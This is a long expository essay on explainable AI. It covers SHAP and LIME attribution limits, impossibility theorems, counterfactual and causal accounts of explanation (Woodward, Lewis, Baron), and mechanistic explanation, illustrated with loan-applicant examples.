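Second model: ½ · (0 − 1) + ½ · (0 − 0) = −½

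Savings get the same score by the same arithmetic. In both models the scores add up to −1, the difference between refusal and approval, as local accuracy requires. But the applicant can't tell from the scores whether she needs to raise only one of the two features, as under the first model, or both, as under the second.

With two features, the scores always sum to v(both) − v(none), and the income score minus the savings score is always v(income) − v(savings). The scores therefore show whether the two middle rows of the table differ, but not whether both are 1 or both are 0. Each change in the formula is a small counterfactual that compares the outputs for two inputs differing in one feature. A SHAP score is an average of such comparisons, and different sets of comparisons can have the same average. More information is lost as the number of features grows, since ten features give 1,024 outputs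 but only ten scores.

LIME can help the applicant tell the two models apart if its weights fall off quickly. When the copy with both features high has almost no weight, the linear formula only has to fit the other three rows. It then gives each feature −1 under the first model and 0 under the second. However, the zeros wrongly suggest that neither feature matters to the second model.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

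In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. In a *complete* method, the scores sum to the actual output minus the average output over the baseline. In a *linear* method, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline values. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

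They suppose that someone wants to use a feature's score to work out how the output responds when that feature moves within some interval around its actual value. The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values outside the interval. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
- The model could belong to a class rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

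Under these assumptions, no test based on the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Suppose we use a test to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income. Its *sensitivity* is how often it is right when the output falls, and its *specificity* is how often it is right when the output rises, each measured on the model where the test does worst. By the theorem, the two can add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip already achieves with 50% for each.

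For a model with one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the applicant's value minus the average output over the baseline. If the output is 0.4 for Sara and also 0.4 on average, her score is zero. The output could still be rising, falling or flat around her income, because the model's outputs at distant incomes can always keep the average at 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

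This result describes the worst case, and trained models might not reach it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For the input and baselines they chose, the score and the slope differed in sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They picked 20 test cases from each dataset. To measure how the output actually changed, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and queried the network on the altered copies. They used the scores to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes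 did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

Several possibilities remain. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. And anyone with black-box access can skip the scores and query the model at the inputs they care about. If a model's output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries will detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

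1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that is not there. For one feature with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

A correctly computed SHAP score is a true statement about an average, and the theorems do not contradict that. The error is to read the score as a statement about what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found this error in a study of clinical trials, which concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

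### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often explain the same output differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and co-workers compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022 and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

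Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see. These include how absent features are treated, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the range of inputs that counts as local. Some methods also pass a quantity backwards through the network, which requires a rule for dividing it between units. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They think asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a mistake, because each follows from its own assumptions.

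That is true of the two baselines for Sara, since both sets of scores are correct averages. But it is less helpful when someone has a specific question. Another 4,000 in savings would get Sara the loan, yet a score of zero for savings suggests it would not. For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then choosing a method that can do it.

### Hiding bias from the sampled inputs

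Perturbation can also produce inputs that no real person would have. For example, a randomly altered loan application might give a 19-year-old the savings of a retired surgeon. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and co-workers used data on reoffending, crime in US communities and German credit applicants to show how a dishonest developer could exploit such inputs.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a classifier designed to hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from a model's outputs for altered copies of real records. Using a detector trained to tell real records from these copies, the classifier judged nearly all real people by a protected feature such as race or gender, but judged most of the copies by a harmless feature. The scores could therefore make the classifier look harmless.

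Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) cites this work as a reason to doubt many current uses of these methods. The obvious defence is to make the copies more realistic, for instance by filling in absent features only from people who match the applicant on the others. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimates of how all the features vary together, which are hard to obtain. This approach can also give nonzero scores to features the model ignores. If a model uses only income, knowing that someone has large savings still raises its expected output, because people with large savings tend to earn more. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two studies in which SHAP gave large scores to irrelevant features in this way.

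A simpler option for an auditor with real records is to change only the gender in each record and compare the outputs. If the detector still classifies the altered records as real, the model will give them the discriminatory decision and the comparison will reveal the bias.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics would object even if the developer were honest and the formula fit well. LIME's scores describe the formula g, which stands in for the model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining black boxes through such stand-ins and for using models that people can understand directly. Babic and co-workers, whom Fleisher quotes, call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". Such explanations offer reasons that may not be the actual ones, and give people the false impression that they understand the model.

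Fleisher sets out the objection as an argument with three premises: the stand-in computes a different function from the original model, its outputs do not always match the original's, and an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. He accepts the first two, since a simple stand-in that matched perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. He rejects the third because scientific models often have both faults and still help people understand things.

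One of his examples is the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do interact, and a more complicated equation accounts for this, but the simple law still shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they make the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*.

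Fleisher argues that LIME idealises in similar ways. Its formula is simple enough to follow. It sets the influence of minor features to exactly zero, indicating that they make no important difference in cases similar to the applicant's. It also leaves out large changes in order to focus on smaller ones that an applicant might actually make.

The reply refutes the claim that stand-ins can never explain anything. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law holds, whereas a LIME user may not know how far from the applicant the formula can be trusted. Fleisher says these explanations must be justified in the same way as scientific models, for instance by making accurate predictions, and he admits that many may not have been yet.

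His defence also concerns understanding which inputs mattered for a decision and what might have changed it. Appealing to idealisation does not address the complaint by Babic and co-workers that post-hoc explanations do not help people understand a model's inner workings. Given the same copies, LIME would produce the same scores for any two programs that compute the lender's rule, whatever steps they follow.

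### Good enough to judge a decision

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) thinks that people affected by a decision often do not need to know a model's inner workings to judge whether the decision was justified. To judge a council's ban on tall buildings, for example, people do not need scans of the members' brains. It is enough to know that the members wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban would do so. Zerilli argues that machines that take over human decisions should meet the same standard unless there is a special reason for a different one.

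He says an explanation has to be short enough to use and has to predict the system's outputs for other inputs much better than chance. One American tool for predicting reoffending used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions. LIME gave a similarly short explanation for a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, highlighting the snow in the background, which was more common in the training pictures of wolves. People can see that this is a bad reason without tracing the network's calculations.

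Zerilli therefore rejects Rudin's demand for perfect fidelity to the original model. He accepts explanations that name a feature the model never received. For example, if a model uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, an explanation that cites race is somewhat misleading, but Zerilli still considers it valuable if it predicts the risk scores accurately. He wants deeper explanations when short explanations predict badly, when the system malfunctions, or when a correlation makes no sense to anyone.

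This defence relies mainly on the demand for accurate predictions, which the evidence above shows attribution scores often fail to meet. Zerilli also assumes good faith on the machine's part, because current systems are too simple to have hidden motives. But the two-part classifier shows that the developer's motives matter too. A formula fitted to LIME's copies could predict the classifier's outputs for other such copies very well and still be wrong about its outputs for real applicants.

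### Making explanations testable

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue more generally that an explanation based on XAI should make predictions that could turn out to be false. Testing these predictions may require new experiments beyond the data used to train and evaluate the model. Boge and Mosig focus mainly on scientists who use XAI to learn about the world. If LIME highlights certain regions in images of tumours, for example, researchers might infer something about the disease. They compare such inferences, when untested, to the "just-so stories" with which, according to critics, some evolutionary biologists could explain the use of any trait.

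A prediction is most useful if rival explanations disagree about it. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E. Leaving out background knowledge, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good test looks for evidence that scores near 1 for one hypothesis and near −1 for its rival.

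The same test works for claims about a model. With the first baseline above, Sara's income scored −1 and her savings scored 0. These scores fit the hypothesis that the model ignores savings, but they also fit a rival hypothesis that it adds the two figures together. Suppose an auditor thinks the two equally likely before she queries the model with Sara's income and another 4,000 in savings. If the model adds the figures, she is 95% sure that it will approve. If it ignores savings, she puts the chance of approval at 5%, in case she has misunderstood something. An approval would raise the probability that the model adds the figures to 0.95, and a refusal would lower it to 0.05. For an approval, the measure is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 for the adding hypothesis and −0.9 for its rival. The lender's model approves, which strongly supports the adding hypothesis over a rival that also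 fit the scores.

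## Whether changing an input reveals a cause of the output

If an auditor adds 4,000 to Sara's savings and the lender's model then approves Sara, the auditor has shown that the model's output depends on savings. The auditor might say that low savings helped cause the refusal. Some critics of XAI would object that its methods pick up only correlations. To judge this objection, we need an account of what a cause is, and philosophers who write about XAI often take theirs from James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*.

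### Woodward's interventions

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, starts from the idea that causes are potential means of changing their effects. He uses a barometer to show how this separates causes from correlations. When air pressure falls, the reading drops and a storm often follows, so low readings and storms go together. But moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm. It also matters how the reading is changed, because someone who lowered it by lowering the air pressure might well get a storm and could wrongly conclude that the barometer had caused it.

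Woodward calls a suitable change an *intervention*. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which he wrote, an intervention on X has to meet four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
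- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for any that lie between X and Y.

Rolling a die and setting a barometer's needle by the result meets all four conditions, but changing the air pressure fails the second. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, or even be able to. Woodward counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides because we can use physics to work out how the tides would respond to a different pull.

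X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed at some value. Whether X is a direct cause can therefore depend on which variables are in the set. One of the two programs for the lender's rule adds income and savings and compares the sum with 84,000. Income is a direct cause of the output relative to income, savings and the output. If we add the computed sum to the set and hold it fixed, changing income doesn't change the output, so relative to this larger set, income affects the output only through the sum. An auditor with black-box access has to work with the smaller set.

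Woodward distinguishes causing from explaining. He holds that an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which requires a generalisation about how the effect varies with its causes. The generalisation must also be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under interventions. "Storms follow low barometer readings" fails as soon as someone moves the needle, but "the model approves totals of 84,000 or more" holds however we change an applicant's income or savings.

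### Lewis's closest worlds

Wachter and colleagues also mention an older account by the philosopher David Lewis, who holds that "if C had happened, E would have happened" is true if some possible world with both C and E is closer to the actual world than any world with C but without E. For Lewis, a cause is, roughly, an event without which its effect would not have happened. He ranks worlds first by whether they avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature, then by how much of history they share exactly with ours. The closest world in which the barometer reads low is therefore usually one where a small "miracle" moves the needle and the air pressure stays as it was. Woodward says interventions play roughly the same role in his own theory as these miracles do in Lewis's.

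Wachter and colleagues use distance for a different purpose than Lewis uses closeness, although distance looks like a numerical version of closeness. Lewis starts from a given supposition, such as that Sara earned 64,000, and uses closeness to work out what else would have been different. Wachter and colleagues choose the supposition by minimising distance, then run the model to find the output. A different distance measure can change which counterfactual the lender reports, but not whether that counterfactual is true.

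The two approaches also hold different things fixed. In Lewis's closest world, Sara's higher income would have its usual effects from then on, so her savings might grow. The search keeps her savings at 20,000, much as Woodward's test for direct causes does.

Lewis and Woodward can disagree about a counterfactual even when they agree on all the facts. Consider whether the model would refuse Sara if her income were between 55,000 and 70,000 and her savings were the same. Her actual income is already in that range, so for Lewis the closest world is the actual one, where the model refused her, and the answer is yes. On Woodward's interventionist reading, the answer is yes only if the model would refuse her at every income in the range. It would not refuse her at 65,000, so the answer is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of this form and favours the interventionist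 answer. That seems right for XAI, since a lender who told Sara that any income in that range meant refusal would mislead her.

### Where the charge of correlation holds

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) argues that existing methods can mislead because they focus on correlations between an algorithm's inputs and outputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) raises a similar worry about feature importance scores. A feature may score highly only because it and the prediction share a common cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do.

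The charge does not hold against an auditor who types inputs into the lender's model, because she sets the income field herself, whatever Sara really earns. The new figure can affect the output only through that field, her reasons for choosing it have no other influence on the model, and the savings field stays at 20,000, so she has met all of Woodward's conditions. Someone who only has a file of old decisions does not meet these conditions and might find that the lender approved most applicants with second homes. The model receives no information about homes, but people who own second homes tend to have large savings.

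Correlation can also come back in through the method, as it does when SHAP fills in absent features from people who resemble the applicant.

It is harder to test whether a model relies on a feature that is not one of its inputs. A network that classifies birds receives pixels, but people want to know whether it relies on wing colour. An auditor can change any pixel but cannot directly set the wing colour, and photographs of red-winged birds may differ from other photographs in many ways. Sani and colleagues therefore use images that people have labelled with such features, together with the network's predictions. An algorithm looks for patterns of statistical independence in these data and infers whether each feature is a cause of the prediction, only shares a hidden cause with it, or could be either. This requires assumptions about how causes show up in statistics. Sani and colleagues note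 that simulating interventions directly, where possible, may be more informative.

The most important limit is that changing a model's input does not change what the input describes, such as a fact about the applicant's life. Cause and effect in the model may even run in the opposite direction from cause and effect in the world. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, gives the example of a flagpole. Its height causes the length of its shadow, but in a program that calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length is the input and the height is the output.

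Woodward distinguishes between direct and total causes. He describes contraceptive pills that raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pills are a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause, because taking them makes no overall difference to the risk. Similarly, income is a direct cause of the model's output, but a better-paid job makes no difference to the decision if moving for it uses up too much of Sara's savings.

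Galhotra and colleagues are more convincing when they say that changes to inputs often do not translate into real-world interventions. Their program, LEWIS, uses Judea Pearl's causal models to estimate the probability that a rejected applicant would have been approved if one attribute had been different, allowing for the effects of that change on other attributes. In their example, an applicant called Maeve would have had an estimated 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the loan for furniture. LEWIS does not require access to the model's internals but, like causal recourse, it does require knowledge of which attributes affect which in people's lives.

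### At least one cause, but perhaps not all

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, tests counterfactual explanations against Woodward's definition. Sara and her figures come from his paper, in which she is 25 and also gives the bank her suburb, marital status and debts. Baron holds that people understand why a model gave an output only if they have true beliefs about what caused it, and that finding an explanation satisfying is not enough. He therefore proposes two guarantees for explanation methods. *Basic causal certification* means that a method always provides genuine information about causes, and *complete causal certification* means that it always identifies all of them.

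In Baron's version, the bank tells Sara that she would have got the loan if her income had been 4,000 higher, if her savings had been 4,000 higher, or if she had been six years younger. Each counterfactual changes one input, keeps the others at their actual values and reverses the decision, so each identifies a cause.

However, counterfactuals that change only one input tend to be rare, and many counterfactuals change 20 or more. Baron deals with this by letting one variable stand for several inputs. If Sara needs both a higher income and a spouse to get the loan, then income and marital status together form one variable, and an intervention on it changes the output. He calls an input *part of a cause* if it is a cause only in combination with others. Grouping also helps when two inputs cannot sensibly vary separately, such as age and date of birth. Since any true counterfactual that reverses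 the decision identifies some group of inputs, the method passes basic certification.

This test can distinguish the two simple rules that gave identical SHAP scores. The applicant in that example had low income and low savings. If the model rejects applicants only when both are low, raising either one leads to approval, so each is a cause. If it rejects applicants when either is low, the applicant must raise both to be approved, so they are parts of one cause.

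Baron's version is narrower than Woodward's because it holds the other inputs at their actual values, while Woodward's allows any value. The applicant's savings are low, so changing her income makes no difference, but it would if her savings were high. Income is therefore a direct cause in Woodward's sense but only part of a cause in Baron's. Baron's version is better suited to questions about a single decision.

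Basic certification can establish that a group of changes makes a difference to the output, but not that each change in the group does. Suppose the lender's form also has a field for suburb, which the model ignores. Changing Sara's income to 64,000 and her suburb to Carlton brings approval, and changing the suburb alone does not. Read literally, Baron's definition makes her suburb part of a cause. The test that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use would exclude it, because it requires every change in the set to be necessary.

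The search can miss causes because it looks for the closest counterfactual. With one choice of distance, it mentioned only Sara's income, although her savings pass the same causal test. Baron's test counts an input as a cause if any possible value of it, however extreme, would reverse the decision.

### Alex's application

Baron uses another loan applicant, Alex, to show why the omissions matter. Alex's form asks for his race as well as his income, age, assets, address, marital status and debts. The bank refuses him, and he suspects that race was the reason. But the bank has deliberately chosen a distance measure so that whenever changing race would reverse a decision, a change in something else that would also reverse it counts as closer. Its explanations therefore never mention race.

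Suppose the bank's model requires income and savings to total 90,000 for people of Alex's race and 84,000 for everyone else. Alex's total is 86,000. The bank truthfully tells him that he would have got the loan with another 4,000 in income. He would also have got it if the form had given a different race, but the bank's distance measure keeps that change off the list.

Race can be harder to detect as a cause if Alex's total is only 80,000. Changing only his race would still leave him 4,000 short, and adding only 4,000 would leave him below the 90,000 he needs. Making both changes would get him approved, so race is part of a cause. An auditor who changed only the race in Alex's record would see another refusal and might clear the bank.

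Baron concludes that people need complete causal information to decide whether to contest a decision, since a challenge can be costly. Wachter and colleagues had already warned that race may matter even if the closest counterfactual leaves it unchanged. As Alex's case shows, the bank can also arrange this. He should therefore give no weight to the absence of race from the bank's list, and should ask for tests that vary race directly. Two records that differ only in race but receive different decisions would show that the model uses race. With a total of 80,000, the auditor can find such a pair by raising Alex's income by 4,000 and then changing only his race.

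If the form asked for address but not race, Alex could correctly say that race was not among the inputs that caused the output, even if the bank used address as a substitute for race. To trace how race influences where people live, he would need the kind of information about the world that LEWIS requires.

Baron's remedy is to give applicants two lists. One is a list they could search like a database, containing every cause and every part of a cause, with a guarantee that there are no others. The other contains counterfactuals that they might be able to act on. The guarantee would require a lot of computation. Alex's seven inputs form 127 possible groups, and 20 inputs form more than a million. For each group, someone has to try different combinations of values until one reverses the decision or none remain. Showing that race did not matter therefore takes far more work than showing that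 it did. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown such a search to be computationally feasible.

### Generalisations and their depth

From Baron's complete list for the lender's rule, Sara would learn that income and savings were the only causes. She still could not work out what would happen if her income rose by 3,000 and her savings by 1,000. Buijsman thinks an explanation should let her do so, and he follows Woodward in requiring a generalisation, much as White and d'Avila Garcez do.

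On this definition, an explanation of an output combines a generalisation with the actual values of the inputs. Both must be at least approximately true. Together they must imply the actual output, and the generalisation must also correctly predict a different output for some other input values. "The model approves totals of 84,000 or more, and Sara's total is 80,000" meets these conditions.

Buijsman argues that a counterfactual alone seems to explain something only when it suggests a generalisation. If someone says that a window would not have broken had the baseball been slower, we readily supply the rule that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. It may be equally true that the window would have survived had the Earth been much more massive, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but this explains very little to someone who knows no physics. Sara may likewise infer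 a rule from the figure of 64,000, but it may not be the right one. Buijsman mentions a classifier that mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, yet labelled the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. People who saw only one of these changes could draw many different conclusions from it.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. Buijsman cites a study by van der Waa and co-workers in which a system gave advice on insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the important factor or predicting the system's advice. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting the advice. The researchers suspected that their rules, which each covered a single decision, were too narrow.

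Woodward's minimum is easy to meet, because the generalisation has to be right about only one alternative. A rule that covered just incomes of 60,000 and 64,000, with savings of 20,000, would come close to satisfying it, yet Sara would learn almost nothing new from it. Judging how informative an explanation is therefore depends mostly on Buijsman's measures of *explanatory depth*.

The first is *abstraction*. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the object was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the object was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. But an explanation can be too abstract. "It pecked because of something stimulating" covers red objects, food, a tickle and an electrical signal to the brain, most of which had nothing to do with this peck. Buijsman therefore wants variables that are abstract but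 specific to the case. He also values *scope*, the range of cases a generalisation covers, and *accuracy*, how well it predicts the outputs in those cases.

| Generalisation about the lender's model | Abstraction | Scope | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings of 20,000, an income of 64,000 or more brings approval | Low: uses the separate figures | Applicants with savings of 20,000 | Exact |
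| An income of 64,000 or more brings approval | Low: uses income alone | All applicants | Wrong for an income of 70,000 with savings of 5,000 |
| A total of 84,000 or more brings approval | Higher: many pairs of figures share a total | All applicants | Exact |
| A complete list of income and savings pairs, with the output for each | Low: uses the separate figures | All applicants | Exact |

The rule about totals does best. The complete list matches it in scope and accuracy, but it only reproduces the model's outputs, and few people could learn anything from it. The choice is usually harder with a real model, because a short rule makes mistakes that a long one avoids. Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one, but he gives no formula for weighing the measures against each other.

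He also extends an explanation's scope to other models. One image classifier recognised a fish called a tench partly by the fingers of the people holding it, because anglers often pose with their catch. A strong but irrelevant correlation in the training data can explain both this behaviour and why a hiring system rejects women. This explanation is broad, but like the earlier one about face recognition, it requires information about the training data.

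None of these measures depends on the steps inside the model, so the rule about totals is an equally deep explanation of either program.

### If a model is a mathematical function

Buijsman's 2022 paper treats inputs as causes of outputs, but in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* he argues that this is strictly speaking a mistake. Developers define a model mathematically, and XAI researchers want to understand the function it computes. A model is also software, which Buijsman regards as an abstract specification that many different computers can carry out. Others describe the signals passing through a medical imaging network as causal processes. Buijsman accepts that causes operate in each computer, but he does not identify the model with any of them.

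Baron gives the example that if 13 had not been prime, it would have had other factors. He says this is not a causal claim, because mathematical objects are not the kind of thing that can have causes. The same reasoning seems to apply to the lender's model if it is a mathematical object. Its output for an income of 64,000 and savings of 20,000 would then be a mathematical fact without a cause.

Buijsman thinks that outputs still *depend* on inputs, and that this is enough for an explanation. If we remove the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention, changes to a model's input can still meet them. But causes also gave explanations a direction. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although we can calculate either from the other. Mathematical dependence may lack this direction. One proposed solution is to get the direction from the fact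 that an input fixes the output, while many inputs could produce the same output. Buijsman replies that counterfactual search undermines this solution, because it picks out the nearest input that gives a chosen output. We could then say that if the model had approved Sara, her income would have been 64,000, which sounds like an explanation in reverse.

His solution appeals to the order in which a program runs. Any computer that runs it must receive the input before it calculates the output, and changing the output afterwards does not alter the input. This restores the causal direction from input to output, but only by relying on the causal order of actual computers.

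If Buijsman is right, very little changes for Sara or Alex. The same queries give the same answers, and a pair of records that differ only in race is just as useful in a complaint. Baron would have to revise his claim that understanding an output requires true beliefs about its causes, since otherwise nobody could understand any model's output. He could instead require true beliefs about what the output depends on. Some explanations would also no longer need to involve changing an input. For example, one theorem shows that, outside special cases, no system can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. This explains why a system that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, without describing what any computer did.

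The two readings differ when a computer malfunctions. Suppose a faulty memory chip makes the lender's computer refuse an applicant whose figures add up to 90,000. A causal explanation of that refusal has to include the chip. On Buijsman's reading, the model itself approves her, so an auditor who queries that computer forms a false belief about the model.

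## Whether input-output facts can explain how a system works

An auditor who queries the lender's model can find out what Sara's refusal depended on and, with enough queries, write down a rule that predicts every decision. Philosophers of science known as mechanists would say that the auditor still hasn't explained how the model works, because she has described none of its parts. Their critics reply that a true account of what depends on what is already an explanation. The two sides have argued mostly about biology and neuroscience, where researchers often know what a system does long before they know what happens inside it.

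### Mechanisms and phenomenal models

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a clock, the entities include gears and the activities include turning. The organisation matters as much as the parts. Whether a clock works depends on where its parts are and when they move, whereas rearranging the grains in a pile of sand doesn't change the pile's mass, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

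The first program for the lender's rule, which adds the figures and compares the sum with 84,000, fits this description well.

A *phenomenal model* describes a system's inputs and outputs but leaves out its inner causal structure. Craver calls such models "complete black boxes" in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). One of his examples is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky but does not explain why they move.

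To explain a system's behaviour, researchers need a *how-actually* model, which describes the parts and activities that really produce it. A conjecture about a mechanism that would give the right outputs, which Craver calls a *how-possibly* model, is not enough, because the system may work differently. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

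His main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Their term for the current carried by sodium ions is

G · m³h · (V − V₀)

where G is the greatest possible conductance of the membrane for sodium, V is the voltage, and V₀ is the voltage at which no sodium would flow on balance. The numbers m and h change with voltage and time. One can read m³h as the probability that three particles in the membrane have all moved into position and that a fourth is not blocking the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, but they insisted that the success of their equation was no evidence for it. They thought that "equations of very different form" would have fitted their data equally well. According to Craver, biologists could explain the pulse only after they discovered the proteins that open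 and close to let the ions through.

*What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* disputes this verdict, arguing that the model leaves out molecular detail on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many smaller events. Craver grants that what Hodgkin and Huxley already knew about membranes and ions gave them a partial explanation, and that their equations explain a good deal once biologists add details of how membranes and ion channels work. Both sides can point to sodium and potassium currents, which are real components of the cell. The statement that Sara would have got the loan with another 4,000 mentions no component of the lender's model, so someone could reject Craver's verdict on Hodgkin and Huxley but accept the same verdict on the statement about Sara.

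Kaplan and Craver turned the idea into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). A model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables should correspond to components, activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, add that a model needs to reveal only some details of the mechanism to meet this requirement.

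Suppose the auditor writes the lender's rule as "income + savings ≥ 84,000". The first program stores the formula's left-hand side, the sum of income and savings, which is 80,000 for Sara. The second program subtracts the income from 84,000 and checks whether the savings cover the remainder, so it never stores the sum. The formula therefore maps well onto the first program but badly onto the second, and the auditor cannot check the mapping without looking inside the program.

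### What mechanisms add

Craver gives a practical reason to care about the mapping even if the formula predicts every decision. A phenomenal model lets us answer some questions about what would happen under other conditions, but knowing the mechanism also lets us work out when the usual relations would change or no longer hold.

Suppose, for example, that a fault fixes the intermediate value in both loan programs at zero. The first program then compares zero with 84,000 and refuses everyone. The second checks whether the applicant's savings cover a remainder of zero and approves everyone. The rule about totals doesn't predict either result, although it matched both programs' decisions exactly until the fault occurred.

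Craver finds indirect support in Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which learned to use a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after he turned the tube over, even though the trap was now on top and could catch nothing. They seemed to have learned which action brought a reward without learning why. If Povinelli is right about them, chimpanzees show the drawback of relying on phenomenal models alone.

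### Explaining a capacity by analysing it

Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), reaches a similar view by a different argument, that laws describe what happens without explaining why or how. Psychologists often call their laws "effects", which he thinks is apt because an effect needs explaining. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form one consonant while a different one is played tend to hear something like the consonant they see. Citing the effect does not explain why a particular person heard what they did, since that experience just is the McGurk effect. Cummins compares such explanations to those of Molière's doctors, who claimed that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

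Predicting what a system will do is different from explaining how it works. For centuries people predicted the tides from tables, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, we understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but nobody can predict its path.

Cummins thinks that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. One way is *functional analysis*, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones and shows how a program organises them. An assembly line can build a car because each worker can do a simple task and the tasks follow in the right order. A person can multiply 27 by 32 because she can multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on. As far as anyone knows, these simpler capacities belong to the whole person and not to separate parts of her brain. An analysis can therefore list a system's steps without specifying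 where they take place.

This makes his account well suited to software. "It adds the two figures and compares the sum with 84,000" is a functional analysis of the lender's model, though not a very interesting one. Cummins thinks an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original capacity and different in kind from it, so that connecting them takes a more elaborate program.

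An analysis may describe a way of doing the task that the system does not use. Craver complains that Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would be enough. But Cummins also requires that an analysis eventually reach capacities that researchers can explain from the system's structure. Otherwise, he says, there is no reason to suppose that they have analysed the capacity as it exists in that system.

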